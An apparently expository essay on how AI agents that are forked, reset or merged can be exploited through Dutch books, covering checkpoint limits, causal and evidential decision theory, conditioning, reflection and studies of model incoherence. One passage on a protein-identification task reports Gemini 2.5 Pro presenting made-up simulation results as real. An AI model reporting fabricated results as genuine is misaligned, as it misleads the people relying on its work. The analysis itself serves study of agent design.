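# Exploitability of AI agents that are forked, reset or merged

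## Copying, resetting and merging an agent, and what a sure loss is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file or paying an invoice, and the surrounding software carries them out. Because it is a program, its operator can do things to it that nobody can do to a person. The operator can *fork* it by starting two or more running copies from one state. The operator can also *reset* it to an earlier saved state, called a *checkpoint*, so that it loses what it has learned since then and its memory of what it has done. Finally, the operator can *merge* several copies by combining their memories or beliefs into one agent that continues running.

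An agent is exploitable if someone can offer it bets or trades that it finds acceptable when offered but that together lose it money whatever happens. The idea comes from two founders of the modern theory of subjective probability. Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing, and Bruno de Finetti worked it out. Most of the theory since then assumes that an agent exists only once and remembers its past. Forking and resetting remove those assumptions, so rules for belief and choice that protect an ordinary agent may leave a forked or reset one exploitable.

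### What an agent's state consists of

A language model on its own keeps nothing between calls. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes it as a stateless engine that maps prompts to responses, and the agent as a persistent loop around that engine that accumulates state as it runs. The agent's state is held in four places. The model's weights are the numbers fixed in training, and ordinary use does not change them. The context is the running text of instructions, past actions and results that the surrounding software sends to the model with every call. Stored memory consists of notes that outlive a conversation and reappear in later ones. Outside records are databases, sent messages, bank balances and whatever the people the agent dealt with wrote down.

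The operations treat these parts very differently.

| Part of the state | Fork | Reset | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The same for every copy | No change | No change |
| Conversation context | Each copy starts with the same text, then diverges | Goes back to the checkpoint | Usually feeds into the combined memory |
| Stored memory | Common to the copies or separate, depending on the system | Goes back only if the checkpoint covers it | Several sets of notes become one |
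| Outside records | One set, which all the copies act on | No change | No change; every copy's past actions stand |

Developers can already fork and rewind agents. Anthropic's developer documentation defines a session as the conversation history: the prompt, every tool call, every result and every response. A fork creates a new session that begins with a copy of that history and leaves the original unchanged. It does not copy files, so if the forked agent edits one, the edit affects every other session working in the same directory. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a user can also rewind the conversation, the code or both to an earlier prompt. Anthropic warns that rewinding undoes edits made with the agent's file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands.

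Agents can also be merged, though more crudely. Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature in research preview, creates a new memory store from an existing one and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. It merges duplicates and replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value. It leaves the old store unchanged, so the operator can discard the new one. When the sessions come from copies that ran in parallel, this process is a merge in the sense used here.

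*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that stores an agent's history in a log that only grows, and computes the model's input from that log. A rewind adds a boundary marker that excludes the later turns from the model's input, and restores the files those turns changed. A fork starts a new agent with the transcript up to a chosen point. Two agents can try different approaches on separate branches, and their operator can compare the branches and merge the work.

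### What a reset leaves in place

A rewind in L3M does not undo anything that has already left the host machine, such as a web request. Other systems have the same limit. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cleans up a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the local files removes the report but leaves the database altered. The paper compares six existing systems that save and restore an agent's workflow or its sandbox (the isolated environment its tools run in), and none of them restored the state of remote services. The paper's own system records a compensating action for each remote change it supports, such as putting the old value back in a database row. This works only for changes that can be reversed, which excludes a message that someone has already read.

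In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026) describe an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval for a single purchase, and authorizes payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L. The restored workspace shows no approval and no payment, so the agent may ask for approval again, or buy from L while the money is on its way to R. They propose an execution record that the agent cannot edit and that the surrounding software checks before allowing any restore or merge. *ACRFence* (2026) treats this as a case of the "output commit problem", long known in computing, in which a system can roll itself back but cannot recall what it has already sent out. Replaying from a checkpoint can add to the damage because in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, the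 steps after the checkpoint run again, including requests to outside services, as LangChain's *use time travel* explains.

After a reset, an agent that bets or trades returns to the beliefs it had at the checkpoint but keeps the debts from its whole history. Any bet it made before the reset still settles, even if its context has no record of it.

### Credence as a price

To say exactly when such an agent is exploitable, we need to connect its beliefs to money. The standard way is to treat a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, as a price. For example, an agent with credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow regards $0.70 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and would buy or sell the ticket at that price. If it buys, it gains $0.30 if it rains and loses $0.70 if it doesn't, so the expected value, calculated using its own credence, is 0.7 × 0.30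 − 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.

Now suppose the agent's credences are inconsistent. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Bayesian epistemology gives the example of an agent with credence 0.51 in both a claim and its negation. If the claim is that it will rain, a counterparty sells the agent both tickets for $1.02 in total, and exactly one of them will pay.

| | Ticket on rain | Ticket on no rain | Total |
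|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | +$0.49 | −$0.51 | −$0.02 |
| It does not rain | −$0.51 | +$0.49 | −$0.02 |

The agent considers each ticket fairly priced, but together the two tickets lose two cents whatever the weather. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that are each acceptable when offered but together produce a sure loss. If both credences had been 0.49, the counterparty would have bought the two tickets from the agent for $0.98 and collected $1.

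If an agent's betting prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side (*Dutch Book Arguments*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, that no such set exists if the prices obey the axioms. Their proofs allow only certain kinds of betting system, such as those with a finite number of bets. This restriction matters because an agent that satisfies the axioms at every moment can still lose to bets spread over time. The axioms do not govern how its credences change from one moment to the next.

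A "sure loss" is a loss that is certain if the agent places the bets and they settle. An incoherent agent may never meet a clever counterparty or may refuse to bet, and a counterparty who took the opposite side of every bet would give it a sure gain. So the argument shows that the agent is vulnerable, not that it will lose money. Philosophers have discussed forced betting, in which an agent must post prices and let an opponent choose which side to take. That set-up is artificial for people, but it is not far from the situation of a trading program instructed to quote prices all day.

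The counterparty should know nothing about the world that the agent does not, since anyone can lose to a better-informed opponent without being irrational. A reset can violate this condition, because the counterparty may remember things that the agent has forgotten.

### Sure loss, expected loss and forgone gain

A sure loss is the strictest criticism one can make of an agent's choices, and it is easily confused with weaker ones. Suppose an agent pays $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. Half the time it ends up $0.40 ahead. It loses $0.10 a ticket on average, and a counterparty who can keep repeating the trade will make money, but no single trade guarantees a loss. This is an *expected loss*, which always depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate the average. An agent with credence 0.6 in heads would calculate that the ticket was fairly priced.

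A *forgone gain* is weaker still. If someone offers the agent the same ticket for $0.40 and it declines, it misses an average gain of $0.10 but keeps everything it had. Arguments about decision rules often show a forgone gain, or an expected loss by the standards of an earlier plan, which a quick reader might mistake for a Dutch book.

### Two copies, two ways to value an act

A counterparty can exploit an agent's beliefs and also the rule that turns those beliefs into choices. The two leading candidates for that rule disagree when the agent is forked.

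Suppose an operator forks an agent into two copies and asks each to cooperate or defect without communicating with the other. Each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the cooperator gets nothing. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* discusses a version with "psychological twins", two people who know they think alike.

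Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an act's value depends on what it causes. One copy's choice has no effect on the other's, so a CDT agent treats the other's choice as fixed, with some probability *p* of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 3*p* dollars and defecting is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* dollars, so defecting is exactly $1 better whatever *p* is. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an act's value depends on what one should expect given that one does it. If the copies choose alike 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = $2.70, while defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = $1.30. So two EDT agents cooperate and get $3 each, while two CDT agents defect and get $1 each. In the terms above, the CDT pair forgoes a gain but does not suffer a sure loss, and a defender of CDT will add that each copy did the best it could given what the other was doing.

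The example assumes that each copy cares only about its own winnings. If the winnings go into one account and both copies care about the total, cooperating adds $2 to the account whatever the other copy does, and the two theories agree that each copy should cooperate. Copies of a company's purchasing agent may well be in that position, so a fork does not automatically produce the dilemma.

### Information sets, perfect recall and plans made in advance

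*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) uses game theory to describe agents that forget. It represents a decision problem as a tree, with a node wherever the agent or chance makes a move and a payoff at the end of each path. An *information set* is a group of the agent's decision points that it cannot tell apart. An agent has *perfect recall* if, at every decision point, it remembers everything it did and learned on the way there. A strategy assigns probabilities to actions at each information set, and these must be the same for every node in the set. The *ex ante optimal policy* is the strategy with the highest expected payoff as judged before the start, which here means before any forking or forgetting.

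Suppose two copies in the same information set each choose A or B, and their common owner receives $1 if the choices differ. "Always A" and "always B" both earn nothing. If each copy independently picks A with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = ½, where it equals $0.50. So the ex ante optimal policy is to toss a coin, whereas an agent with perfect recall never strictly needs to randomize when it faces only chance. Tewolde and colleagues give the practical example of a content recommender that runs on many phones, has no contact with its makers for a day, and has to try out different material. If every phone follows the same fixed rule, the makers learn very little.

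CDT and EDT also disagree here. If the current plan is "always A", a CDT agent considers changing its own move to B while the other copy stays with A, and expects $1. The other copy reasons the same way, so both play B and the owner gets nothing. An EDT agent assumes that changing its move at one node changes it at every node in the information set, so it sees no benefit in switching to B outright but expects $0.50 from switching to the coin.

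### From software operations to formal problems

A reset is a loss of perfect recall. How much the agent loses depends on what the software shows it afterwards, since a log on disk doesn't help a model that never sees it. Planarian stores a description and the outcomes of earlier attempts with a saved state, and gives these to the restored agent in its context. That agent has forgotten less than one restored with only the old transcript, which may also be unsure what time it is or whether it has faced the same choice before, as in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

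A fork creates uncertainty about *self-location*. A copy can know every fact about the world, including that two copies are running, and still not know which one it is. The uncertainty lasts only while the copies have no information that tells them apart. Anthropic's software gives a forked session its own identifier, so a copy that could read its identifier and knew which one belonged to the original would know which copy it was.

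Merging agents requires combining their beliefs. Keeping the latest value, as *Dreams* does with contradictions, is sensible for a customer's address but a poor rule for credences, because the older credence may rest on better evidence. Averaging has to account for the copies' common past to avoid counting their shared evidence twice.

People rarely face these problems, and when they do, the details are vague. Human memory fades in ways that are hard to predict and model, whereas Tewolde and colleagues point out that it is clear what a software agent will and will not remember. Sometimes the forgetting is deliberate. In one of their examples, a driving assistant must judge a human driver's skill to decide whether to take over, but may not store information about that person. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) argues that cases with AI agents also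 avoid a persistent worry about such thought experiments, that the story may be incoherent once someone fills in the details. A program's details are available, so anyone who has the code can run it twice, erase its memory and watch what it does.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that the copies need not be exact, in reply to the usual objection that exact copies are too rare to matter. It says cooperating still seems prudent against an opponent who matches one's choice 90% of the time. At the payoffs used above, EDT favours cooperation whenever the probability of a match is greater than two in three.

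## Changing beliefs over time, and the bets that punish departures from conditioning

The axioms of probability don't specify how an agent should change its credences when it learns something. Under the standard rule, *conditioning*, an agent that learns E should set its new credence in any claim H equal to its old credence in H given E, P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E). An agent that plans to follow any other rule is vulnerable to a *diachronic* Dutch book, in which the bets are placed at different times.

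The philosopher David Lewis worked out the bets that exploit departures from conditioning. He explains in *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis, 2010) that he had assumed the argument was well known but could not find it in print, so he wrote it up as a course handout in 1972. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with Lewis's permission.

### The Lewis and Teller bets

Suppose a purchasing agent is waiting to hear whether a supplier will confirm an order. E is the claim that the supplier confirms today, and H is the claim that the goods arrive by Friday. The agent has P(E) = 0.5 and P(H | E) = 0.8, so conditioning would take it to 0.8 in H when the confirmation comes. Instead it plans to move to 0.7, perhaps because its designers told it to discount whatever suppliers tell it. (If the discount is justified, P(H | E) should already include it.)

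A counterparty who knows the plan makes three trades, all at the agent's own prices:

1. Before the news, the counterparty sells the agent a *conditional bet* on H given E for $0.80. If E turns out true, the bet pays $1 if H is true and nothing otherwise. If E turns out false, the counterparty refunds the $0.80.
2. Also before the news, it sells the agent a ticket that pays $0.10 if E is true, for $0.05.
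3. If E turns out true, it buys from the agent an ordinary $1 ticket on H for $0.70, which is now the agent's fair price. If E is false, it does nothing more.

| | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet on H given E | +$0.20 | −$0.80 | $0.00 |
| Side bet on E | +$0.05 | +$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Later sale of a ticket on H | −$0.30 | +$0.70 | no trade |
| Total | −$0.05 | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

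If E is true, the agent has bought a ticket on H for 80 cents and sold one for 70, so it loses 10 cents whether or not the goods arrive. These two trades lose money only if E is true, but with the side bet added, the agent loses 5 cents whether or not E is true.

If the agent planned to move to 0.9 instead, the counterparty would reverse the first and third trades, keep the side bet, and make the same 5 cents. In general, the sure loss per $1 ticket is P(E) multiplied by the gap between P(H | E) and the credence the agent adopts. The loss is therefore very small when the evidence is unlikely: with P(E) = 0.01, a gap of 0.1 loses the agent a tenth of a cent.

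The argument assumes that the counterparty knows in advance which way the agent will depart from conditioning, and that the agent judges each bet on its own. An agent that foresaw all three trades would refuse the first two. But after E it would still be willing to sell for 70 cents something it now values at 80 cents given E. Foresight therefore prevents the sure loss, but the departure from conditioning still loses the agent 5 cents on average by its present credences.

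### Why conditioning protects an agent, and when it doesn't

Conversely, nobody can make a Dutch book of this kind against an agent whose credences obey the axioms and who conditions. Suppose the agent knows a list of possible pieces of evidence, exactly one of which it will learn. Any bet it accepts beforehand has an expected value of at least zero by its present credences, and any bet it accepts after learning an item has an expected value of at least zero by its credences conditional on that item. If we weight the later values by the present probability of each item and add them to the value of the earlier bets, we get the expected value of the whole series by the agent's initial credences, which must also be at least zero. A series that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so the agent can't end up accepting one.

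The first easily missed assumption in this proof is that the items on the list exclude one another and cover every case, and that the agent conditions on the one it actually received. Suppose exactly one of three suppliers, A, B and C, has a laptop in stock, and the agent gives each a credence of 1/3. An assistant program that knows the answer will name whichever of B and C has none, choosing at random if both have none. It names B. The agent conditions on "B has none in stock", which is true, and raises its credence in A to 1/2. The agent would have done the same if the program had named C. So a counterparty can buy a ticket on A from the agent beforehand for 33 cents and sell one back afterwards for 50, a sure profit of about 17 cents.

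The agent's mistake was to treat "B has none" and "C has none" as mutually exclusive, when both can be true. It actually learned that the program named B, and conditioning on that leaves its credence in A at 1/3. An agent that constantly reads tool outputs and search results can easily make this mistake, because what a message says is usually less informative than the fact that the agent received that message rather than another.

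The proof also requires that the agent doesn't forget. Conditioning only adds information, so it cannot describe a reset. Finally, the counterparty's later offers may depend only on what the agent has learned, because a Dutch book can't rely on information the agent lacks.

### Trusting one's future credences

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen used the same style of betting argument to defend a stronger principle, *reflection*. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* describes it as the principle that an agent's present credence in a claim should roughly equal the credence it expects to have later. In van Fraassen's exact version, one's present credence in H, conditional on one's future credence in H being *r*, should also be *r*.

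Suppose our purchasing agent is about to read a vendor's sales material. It thinks there is a 50% chance that it will come away with credence 0.9 that the product meets the specification. It also thinks that, even then, the product would have only a 60% chance of meeting it, because the material is persuasive and the agent is gullible. It therefore violates reflection. Before the reading, the counterparty pays the agent $0.60 for a bet on the product that is called off unless the agent's credence reaches 0.9. It also sells the agent, for $0.15, a side bet that pays $0.30 if the credence reaches 0.9. If the credence does reach 0.9, the counterparty sells the agent an ordinary ticket on the product for $0.90. The agent then loses 30 cents on the product bets and gains 15 on the side bet, for a net loss of 15 cents. If the credence doesn't reach 0.9, the agent loses the 15 cents it paid for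 the side bet.

But the agent seems right to distrust its later self. Anyone who expects to be drunk, misled, or missing an important memory has good reason not to adopt their future credences now. If reflection is false and a diachronic Dutch book still supports it, the argument for conditioning is suspect too. Briggs proposed the "suppositional test" to separate the books that reveal incoherence from those an agent can safely ignore. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that the test's standard for coherence is too strict and that it misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

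Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, separates reflection from conditioning in a different way. Van Fraassen's Dutch book works only if the counterparty finds out, without error, whether the agent's new credence is *r*. If the credence reaches 0.9 but the counterparty doesn't notice, it won't offer the last ticket. If the product then fails to meet the specification, the agent ends up 75 cents ahead, so the loss isn't sure. Rescorla shows that without this assumption about the counterparty, an agent who obeys the probability axioms and updates by conditioning is safe even if it violates reflection, whereas an agent who updates in some other way is still open to a sure loss. In a reply, *Reflection and conditionalization*, van Fraassen (2023) describes this as a setting with a weakened concept of sure loss and weaker assumptions about how well agents know their own minds.

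Rescorla's point is convincing for people, because nobody can read a person's exact credences, not even that person. It is weaker for some software agents. If a trading agent has to quote prices, the counterparty can make the bets depend on the quote instead of the credence behind it. Everyone can see whether the quote reached 90 cents, so the bets can be settled without dispute even if the agent is wrong about what it believes.

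Random variation in an agent's answers causes a related problem. Suppose the agent's credence in H is now 0.8, and its next quote will be 0.7 or 0.9, depending on a random number unrelated to H. Its expected future credence is 0.8, so it satisfies the rough form of reflection but not van Fraassen's. The counterparty sells the agent a bet on H conditional on the quote being 0.7 and buys one from it conditional on the quote being 0.9, both at 80 cents. After the agent gives its new quote, the counterparty closes out whichever bet is in effect at that price and makes a sure 10 cents. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an agent built on one may have this problem even if its reasoning is sound.

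### How much a counterparty can extract

In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) derived the largest share of its money that an agent stands to lose, which we can't work out just from a sure loss of 5 cents on a $1 ticket. They call a model *coherent* about a question if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after each possible piece of news, weighted by the probability it gives each one. They measure the difference between the current prediction and this average by the *total variation distance* D, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any event. For a yes-or-no claim, D is the gap between the two credences.

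In the supplier example, suppose the agent also has P(H | not E) = 0.4 and will correctly move to 0.4 if no confirmation comes. Its credence in H today is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60, but its expected credence tomorrow is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, so D = 0.05. Reason and colleagues give a set of bets that exploits this gap. Today the counterparty sells the agent a ticket on H for $0.60 and buys from it, for $0.55, a contract that pays whatever the agent's price for that ticket is tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent pays that price on the contract and receives the same amount by selling a ticket on H. The two tickets cancel, and the agent loses 5 cents whether or not confirmation comes and whether or not H is true.

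The counterparty wants to make these trades as large as possible, but the agent must always hold enough money to cover the largest possible payout on everything it has sold, which limits their size. Suppose the agent starts with $1 and D = 0.1. If the counterparty trades at a stake of *s* dollars, the agent has 1 − 0.1*s* dollars left after the first day and may owe up to *s*, so *s* can be at most 1/1.1, or about 91 cents. The sure loss is a tenth of that, or about 9% of the agent's starting wealth. In general, the largest sure loss is a fraction D/(1 + D) of the agent's starting wealth.

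Reason and colleagues also prove that no other set of trades in their protocol forces a larger sure loss. The sure loss L is at most D times the spread between the best and worst payoffs of the agent's first-day position on the question. The rule about covering payouts limits that spread to 1 − L. So L ≤ D(1 − L), which rearranges to the same formula, L ≤ D/(1 + D). Even at the maximum discrepancy, D = 1, the agent can lose at most half its money on a single update.

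The bound covers one update. If a counterparty could repeat the book ten times with D = 0.1 each time, the agent would end up with about 39% of what it started with. An ordinary agent might change its behavior before then, but a reset agent returns to the same beliefs and so has the same D each time.

The protocol also misses errors that cancel on average, because it allows contracts on the question and on the news, but not on the two together. Suppose the agent moved to 0.7 after a confirmation, where it should have moved to 0.8, and to 0.5 without one, where it should have moved to 0.4. Its expected future credence would be exactly 0.60 and D would be zero, yet it would still lose 5 cents on the Lewis and Teller conditional bet.

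### How incoherent real predictive models are

Reason and colleagues use a kind of forking to measure incoherence. They draw imaginary new data from a trained model's own predictions, update a copy of the model on that data, and record how its prediction moves. They then repeat this from the original model, often hundreds of times. Their *incoherence ratio* divides the squared size of the average movement by the spread of the individual movements around that average. A coherent model scores zero because its predictions change with new data but don't drift in a direction predictable from the model's existing predictions. Anyone with a copy of an agent could do the same, including a counterparty looking for a profitable trade.

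They tested exact Bayesian methods, approximations to them, and models not presented as Bayesian on eight standard datasets, three with numerical targets and five with categorical ones. The exact methods scored zero to within measurement error. CatBoost, a popular decision-tree method, had a median score of 0.90 on the numerical datasets and 0.27 on the categorical ones. The results for TabPFN, a transformer trained to predict from tables, show that good predictions don't guarantee coherent updating. One variant or another of TabPFN was the most accurate model on seven of the eight datasets, but its scores were mostly around 0.1. On every categorical dataset, its score was at least ten times that of a simpler approximation that was generally less accurate.

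BART, another method based on decision trees, had a median score of 0.71 on the numerical datasets, and most of this came from randomness in fitting. Refitting it on exactly the same data with a new random seed moved its predictions about as much as new data did. Two copies of such a model could therefore quote different prices even if they were fitted to the same data.

Next they asked whether incoherence changes what a model does. They studied decisions about which data to collect next, not bets. Several standard formulas measure how much a model stands to learn from a candidate observation. One subtracts the model's expected uncertainty after the observation from its current uncertainty. Another uses the average of the model's expected future predictions in place of its current prediction. For a coherent model these formulas always agree, so people use them interchangeably.

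In one experiment, a regression model used a common approximation that ignores correlations between its parameters. It started with 25 data points and chose 100 more. The model and its predictions were the same with both formulas, but its choices were worse than random with the first and nearly as good as an exact Bayesian's with the second.

The main experiment compared eight approximate neural-network models across 1,000 artificial tasks. In each task, a model chose one of ten batches of data. The two formulas picked different batches on 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, but always agreed for an exact Bayesian baseline. A third standard formula, which measures how far the prediction is expected to move, disagreed with the second on only 1% to 20% of decisions. The table shows the baseline and five of the eight models. Costs and inaccuracy are in nats, the natural-logarithm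 unit of information.

| Model | Incoherence ratio | Decisions where the first two formulas disagreed | Average cost of a disagreement | Inaccuracy before the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayes | 0 | 0% | none | 0.171 |
| Transformer trained on similar tasks | 0.010 | 26% | 0.0035 | 0.168 |
| Laplace approximation (full) | 0.019 | 33% | 0.022 | 0.270 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.010 | 80% | 0.030 | 0.362 |
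| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.018 | 52% | 0.038 | 0.406 |
| Dropout | 0.117 | 54% | 0.056 | 0.478 |

The loss from a disagreement rises with inaccuracy much more steadily than with incoherence. The transformer and Bayes by backprop (which learns a range of values for each weight in the network) are equally incoherent, but the average loss per disagreement is almost nine times as large for Bayes by backprop. Across all eight models, the average loss had a rank correlation of 0.90 with inaccuracy and 0.24 with the incoherence ratio. The first formula also gave the better choice in 37% to 49% of disagreements, so incoherence often does no harm even when it changes a decision. Reason and colleagues conclude that incoherence is a warning sign, but that the damage depends mainly on accuracy.

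That conclusion holds when nobody is trying to exploit the model. The data in the experiments weren't chosen to take advantage of the model's inconsistencies, but a counterparty chooses its bets to do so. The D/(1 + D) bound doesn't depend on accuracy, so a model whose current and future predictions disagree loses the same fraction to a well-informed counterparty whichever prediction is closer to the truth.

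### Tests on language models

None of those models was a general-purpose language model. For language models, the most direct evidence on Dutch books comes from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, October 2026), which asked three models for probabilities of future events and looked for sets of bets that would guarantee the model a loss. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, all older or smaller than the leading models of that time. The paper used ten scenarios to test each of three requirements: that two wordings of the same event get the same probability, that a broader event is at least as probable as a narrower one it includes, and that probabilities add up correctly.

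When each question was asked in a separate conversation, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and requirement. When the questions were asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. A model that can see its earlier answers can keep later ones consistent with them.

These books are all *synchronic*, meaning they treat the model's answers as bets available at one moment, so they don't test updating. They are relevant to forks, though, because separate conversations with one model are separate running copies that start from the same weights and share no memory. A counterparty could buy a ticket in one conversation and sell the same ticket, worded differently, in another.

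The second half of the study did test updating, by comparing the models with exact Bayesian calculations. In one environment, the models had to identify a fictional protein from measurements, given the prior probabilities and all the distributions needed to calculate the correct answer. In a typical case, after one measurement, Gemma 4 without its reasoning mode gave the leading candidate a probability of 0.643 and the runner-up 0.357. The correct values were 0.967 and 0.033, which the same model found exactly when it could reason first. Without reasoning, all five models in this part of the study finished with a probability on the true answer at least 30 percentage points lower than that of a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the best of them matched that agent.

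A harder version had no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation but couldn't run one, and it reported made-up results as real. It put 85% on a candidate whose correct probability was 26%. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it gave zero to two candidates whose correct probabilities were 16% and 26%. An agent with zero credence in a claim would give away a ticket on it, and conditioning can never raise that credence. Once the model could run Python code, it came close to the right answer.

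The protein task compared the model's updates with a correct calculation, not with prices the model had quoted earlier, so a wrong update doesn't necessarily expose it to a Dutch book. But the results suggest one way a Dutch book could arise. An agent that reasons carefully when it prices a conditional bet, then answers quickly once the evidence is in, could buy at 97 cents and sell at 64.

Two studies that Filbry and colleagues review come closer to testing whether a language model's beliefs are consistent over time. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) found that when language models learn from examples in their context, their predictions depend on the order of the examples and drift in ways a Bayesian's would not. Two forked copies that have read the same documents in a different order may therefore quote different prices for the same bet. Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the credences that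 models reported after seeing evidence with those implied by their own stated priors and likelihoods, and found the models "not (consistently)" Bayesian. No one in any of this work offered a language model a series of bets over time and collected the winnings.

### Copies that spend one owner's money

David Christensen accepts Dutch book arguments about credences held at a single moment but rejects diachronic ones. In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991) he points out that a counterparty can also make a book against two different people. Suppose one has credence 0.8 in H and the other 0.7. The counterparty sells the first a ticket that pays $1 if H is true for 80 cents, buys an identical ticket from the second for 70, and keeps 10 cents whatever happens. This doesn't show that either person is irrational, since they may have different evidence or weigh it differently. Christensen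 sees no reason why a book against an agent's earlier and later credences should show that the agent is irrational either.

Lewis's defenders can reply that two people don't share a plan or a wallet, while an agent and its later self do. Forked copies with one account have the wallet without necessarily having the plan. Suppose one copy of the purchasing agent has read the shipping forecasts and another has read the supplier's accounts, and they come to 0.8 and 0.7 in H. Christensen is right that neither copy's belief is at fault. But the counterparty's 10 cents now comes out of one account, and the owner has lost it for certain. The owner doesn't need to find out which copy is wrong. Banks with several trading desks face the same difficulty, and a common fix is to send every trade through one book that shows the firm's total position. (If each copy had its own account and cared only about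 that, there would be no single loser and Christensen's conclusion would stand as it is.)

Such losses can occur even when every copy conditions properly, as in a puzzle that philosophers usually tell with coloured hats. An operator forks an agent into three copies and gives each a random bit, 0 or 1. The chance that the three bits are not all the same is 3/4, so before the fork the agent buys a ticket for 75 cents that pays $1 if they are not. Each copy then sees the other two copies' bits but not its own. At least two of the three bits must match, so at least one copy sees a matching pair, and its credence that the ticket will pay falls to 1/2. The counterparty offers to buy one ticket for 50 cents from any copy that wants to sell. It always finds a seller, so the owner loses 25 cents whatever the bits are.

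All three copies conditioned correctly on the bits they saw. The proof that conditioning is safe doesn't apply, because the second trade depends on which copies are willing to sell, and no copy knows that when it sets its price. A copy can allow for this by treating the sale as evidence. If the bits are not all the same, exactly one copy wants to sell, and it certainly makes the sale. If they are all the same, all three want to sell, and each has a one-in-three chance of being picked by the counterparty. So a copy that sees a matching pair and whose offer goes through should have credence (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4 that the bits are not all the same, and shouldn't accept less than 75 cents. Traders call this problem adverse selection.

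Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects diachronic Dutch book arguments for a more general reason. In Hedden's view, rationality constrains an agent only at a single moment. What you ought to do depends on your present state of mind, and your options are just the decisions you can make now. A sequence of trades spread over a day is not an option at any moment of that day, so it can't be irrational, even if it predictably loses money. In the supplier example, the agent made two fair trades in the morning and one in the afternoon, so on this view there is nothing to criticize.

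This seems right about the copies. A copy can't undo what another copy has bought, and an agent fresh from a reset can't take account of a trade it has no record of, so it would be strange to call either irrational for the overall loss. But a developer chooses the software's updating rule before the agent runs, and makes that decision at a single moment. Suppose the developer has the agent's original credences and can install either conditioning or the rule that moves to 0.7. By those credences, the second rule guarantees a loss if a counterparty who knows about it turns up, and conditioning doesn't. We can therefore use Hedden's theory to criticize a developer who installs the second rule anyway. People often can't bind their later selves, which is part of the appeal of judging them one moment at a time, but a developer can bind every copy of an agent by writing the rule into its code.

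## Forgetting, and the counterparty who remembers

An agent programmed to update by conditioning has no rule for what happens when its operator resets it. Learning E by conditioning raises the agent's credence in E to 1. Later conditioning can't lower it, because for any new evidence F that the agent thought possible, P(E | F) = P(E and F) / P(F) = P(F) / P(F) = 1. A reset returns the credence to its value before the agent learned E. For example, an agent that read a supplier's confirmation this morning may be back at credence 0.5 in what the supplier confirmed by lunchtime.

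Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, lists the loss of evidence among many complaints about the rule, and examines a replacement that several philosophers have suggested. The agent keeps one fixed set of starting credences, its *ur-priors*, and always conditions them on all the evidence it currently has. When it loses a piece of evidence, it also loses the conclusions that depended on it. A language-model agent already works somewhat like this, with its fixed weights as the ur-priors and its context as the evidence. If the software drops the confirmation from the context, the model answers as if the confirmation had never come. The ur-prior rule therefore gives a sensible credence after a reset, but the agent can still lose money.

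### The forgotten dinner and the road to Shangri-La

In William Talbott's 1991 example, which Briggs retells, a woman eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget what she ate. She will still remember that she eats spaghetti one night in ten, so her credence that she had it tonight will then be 0.10. The reflection principle requires her present credence to match the credence she expects to have later, so it should be 0.10 now, even with the plate in front of her. That is plainly wrong. Similarly, an agent that has just read an invoice has no reason to doubt it merely because its operator will clear its context tonight.

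In an example Frank Arntzenius gave in 2003, a traveler can lose her certainty about which route she took merely because her memories might have been replaced, even if they were not. Guardians toss a fair coin to decide how she will reach the city of Shangri-La. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains and keeps her memories of them. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, and the guardians then replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. Suppose it lands heads. On the mountain path she is certain which way she is going. Once she arrives, she knows that she would remember mountains whichever way she had come, so her memories are no evidence of her route, and her credence that she came by the mountains falls to ½.

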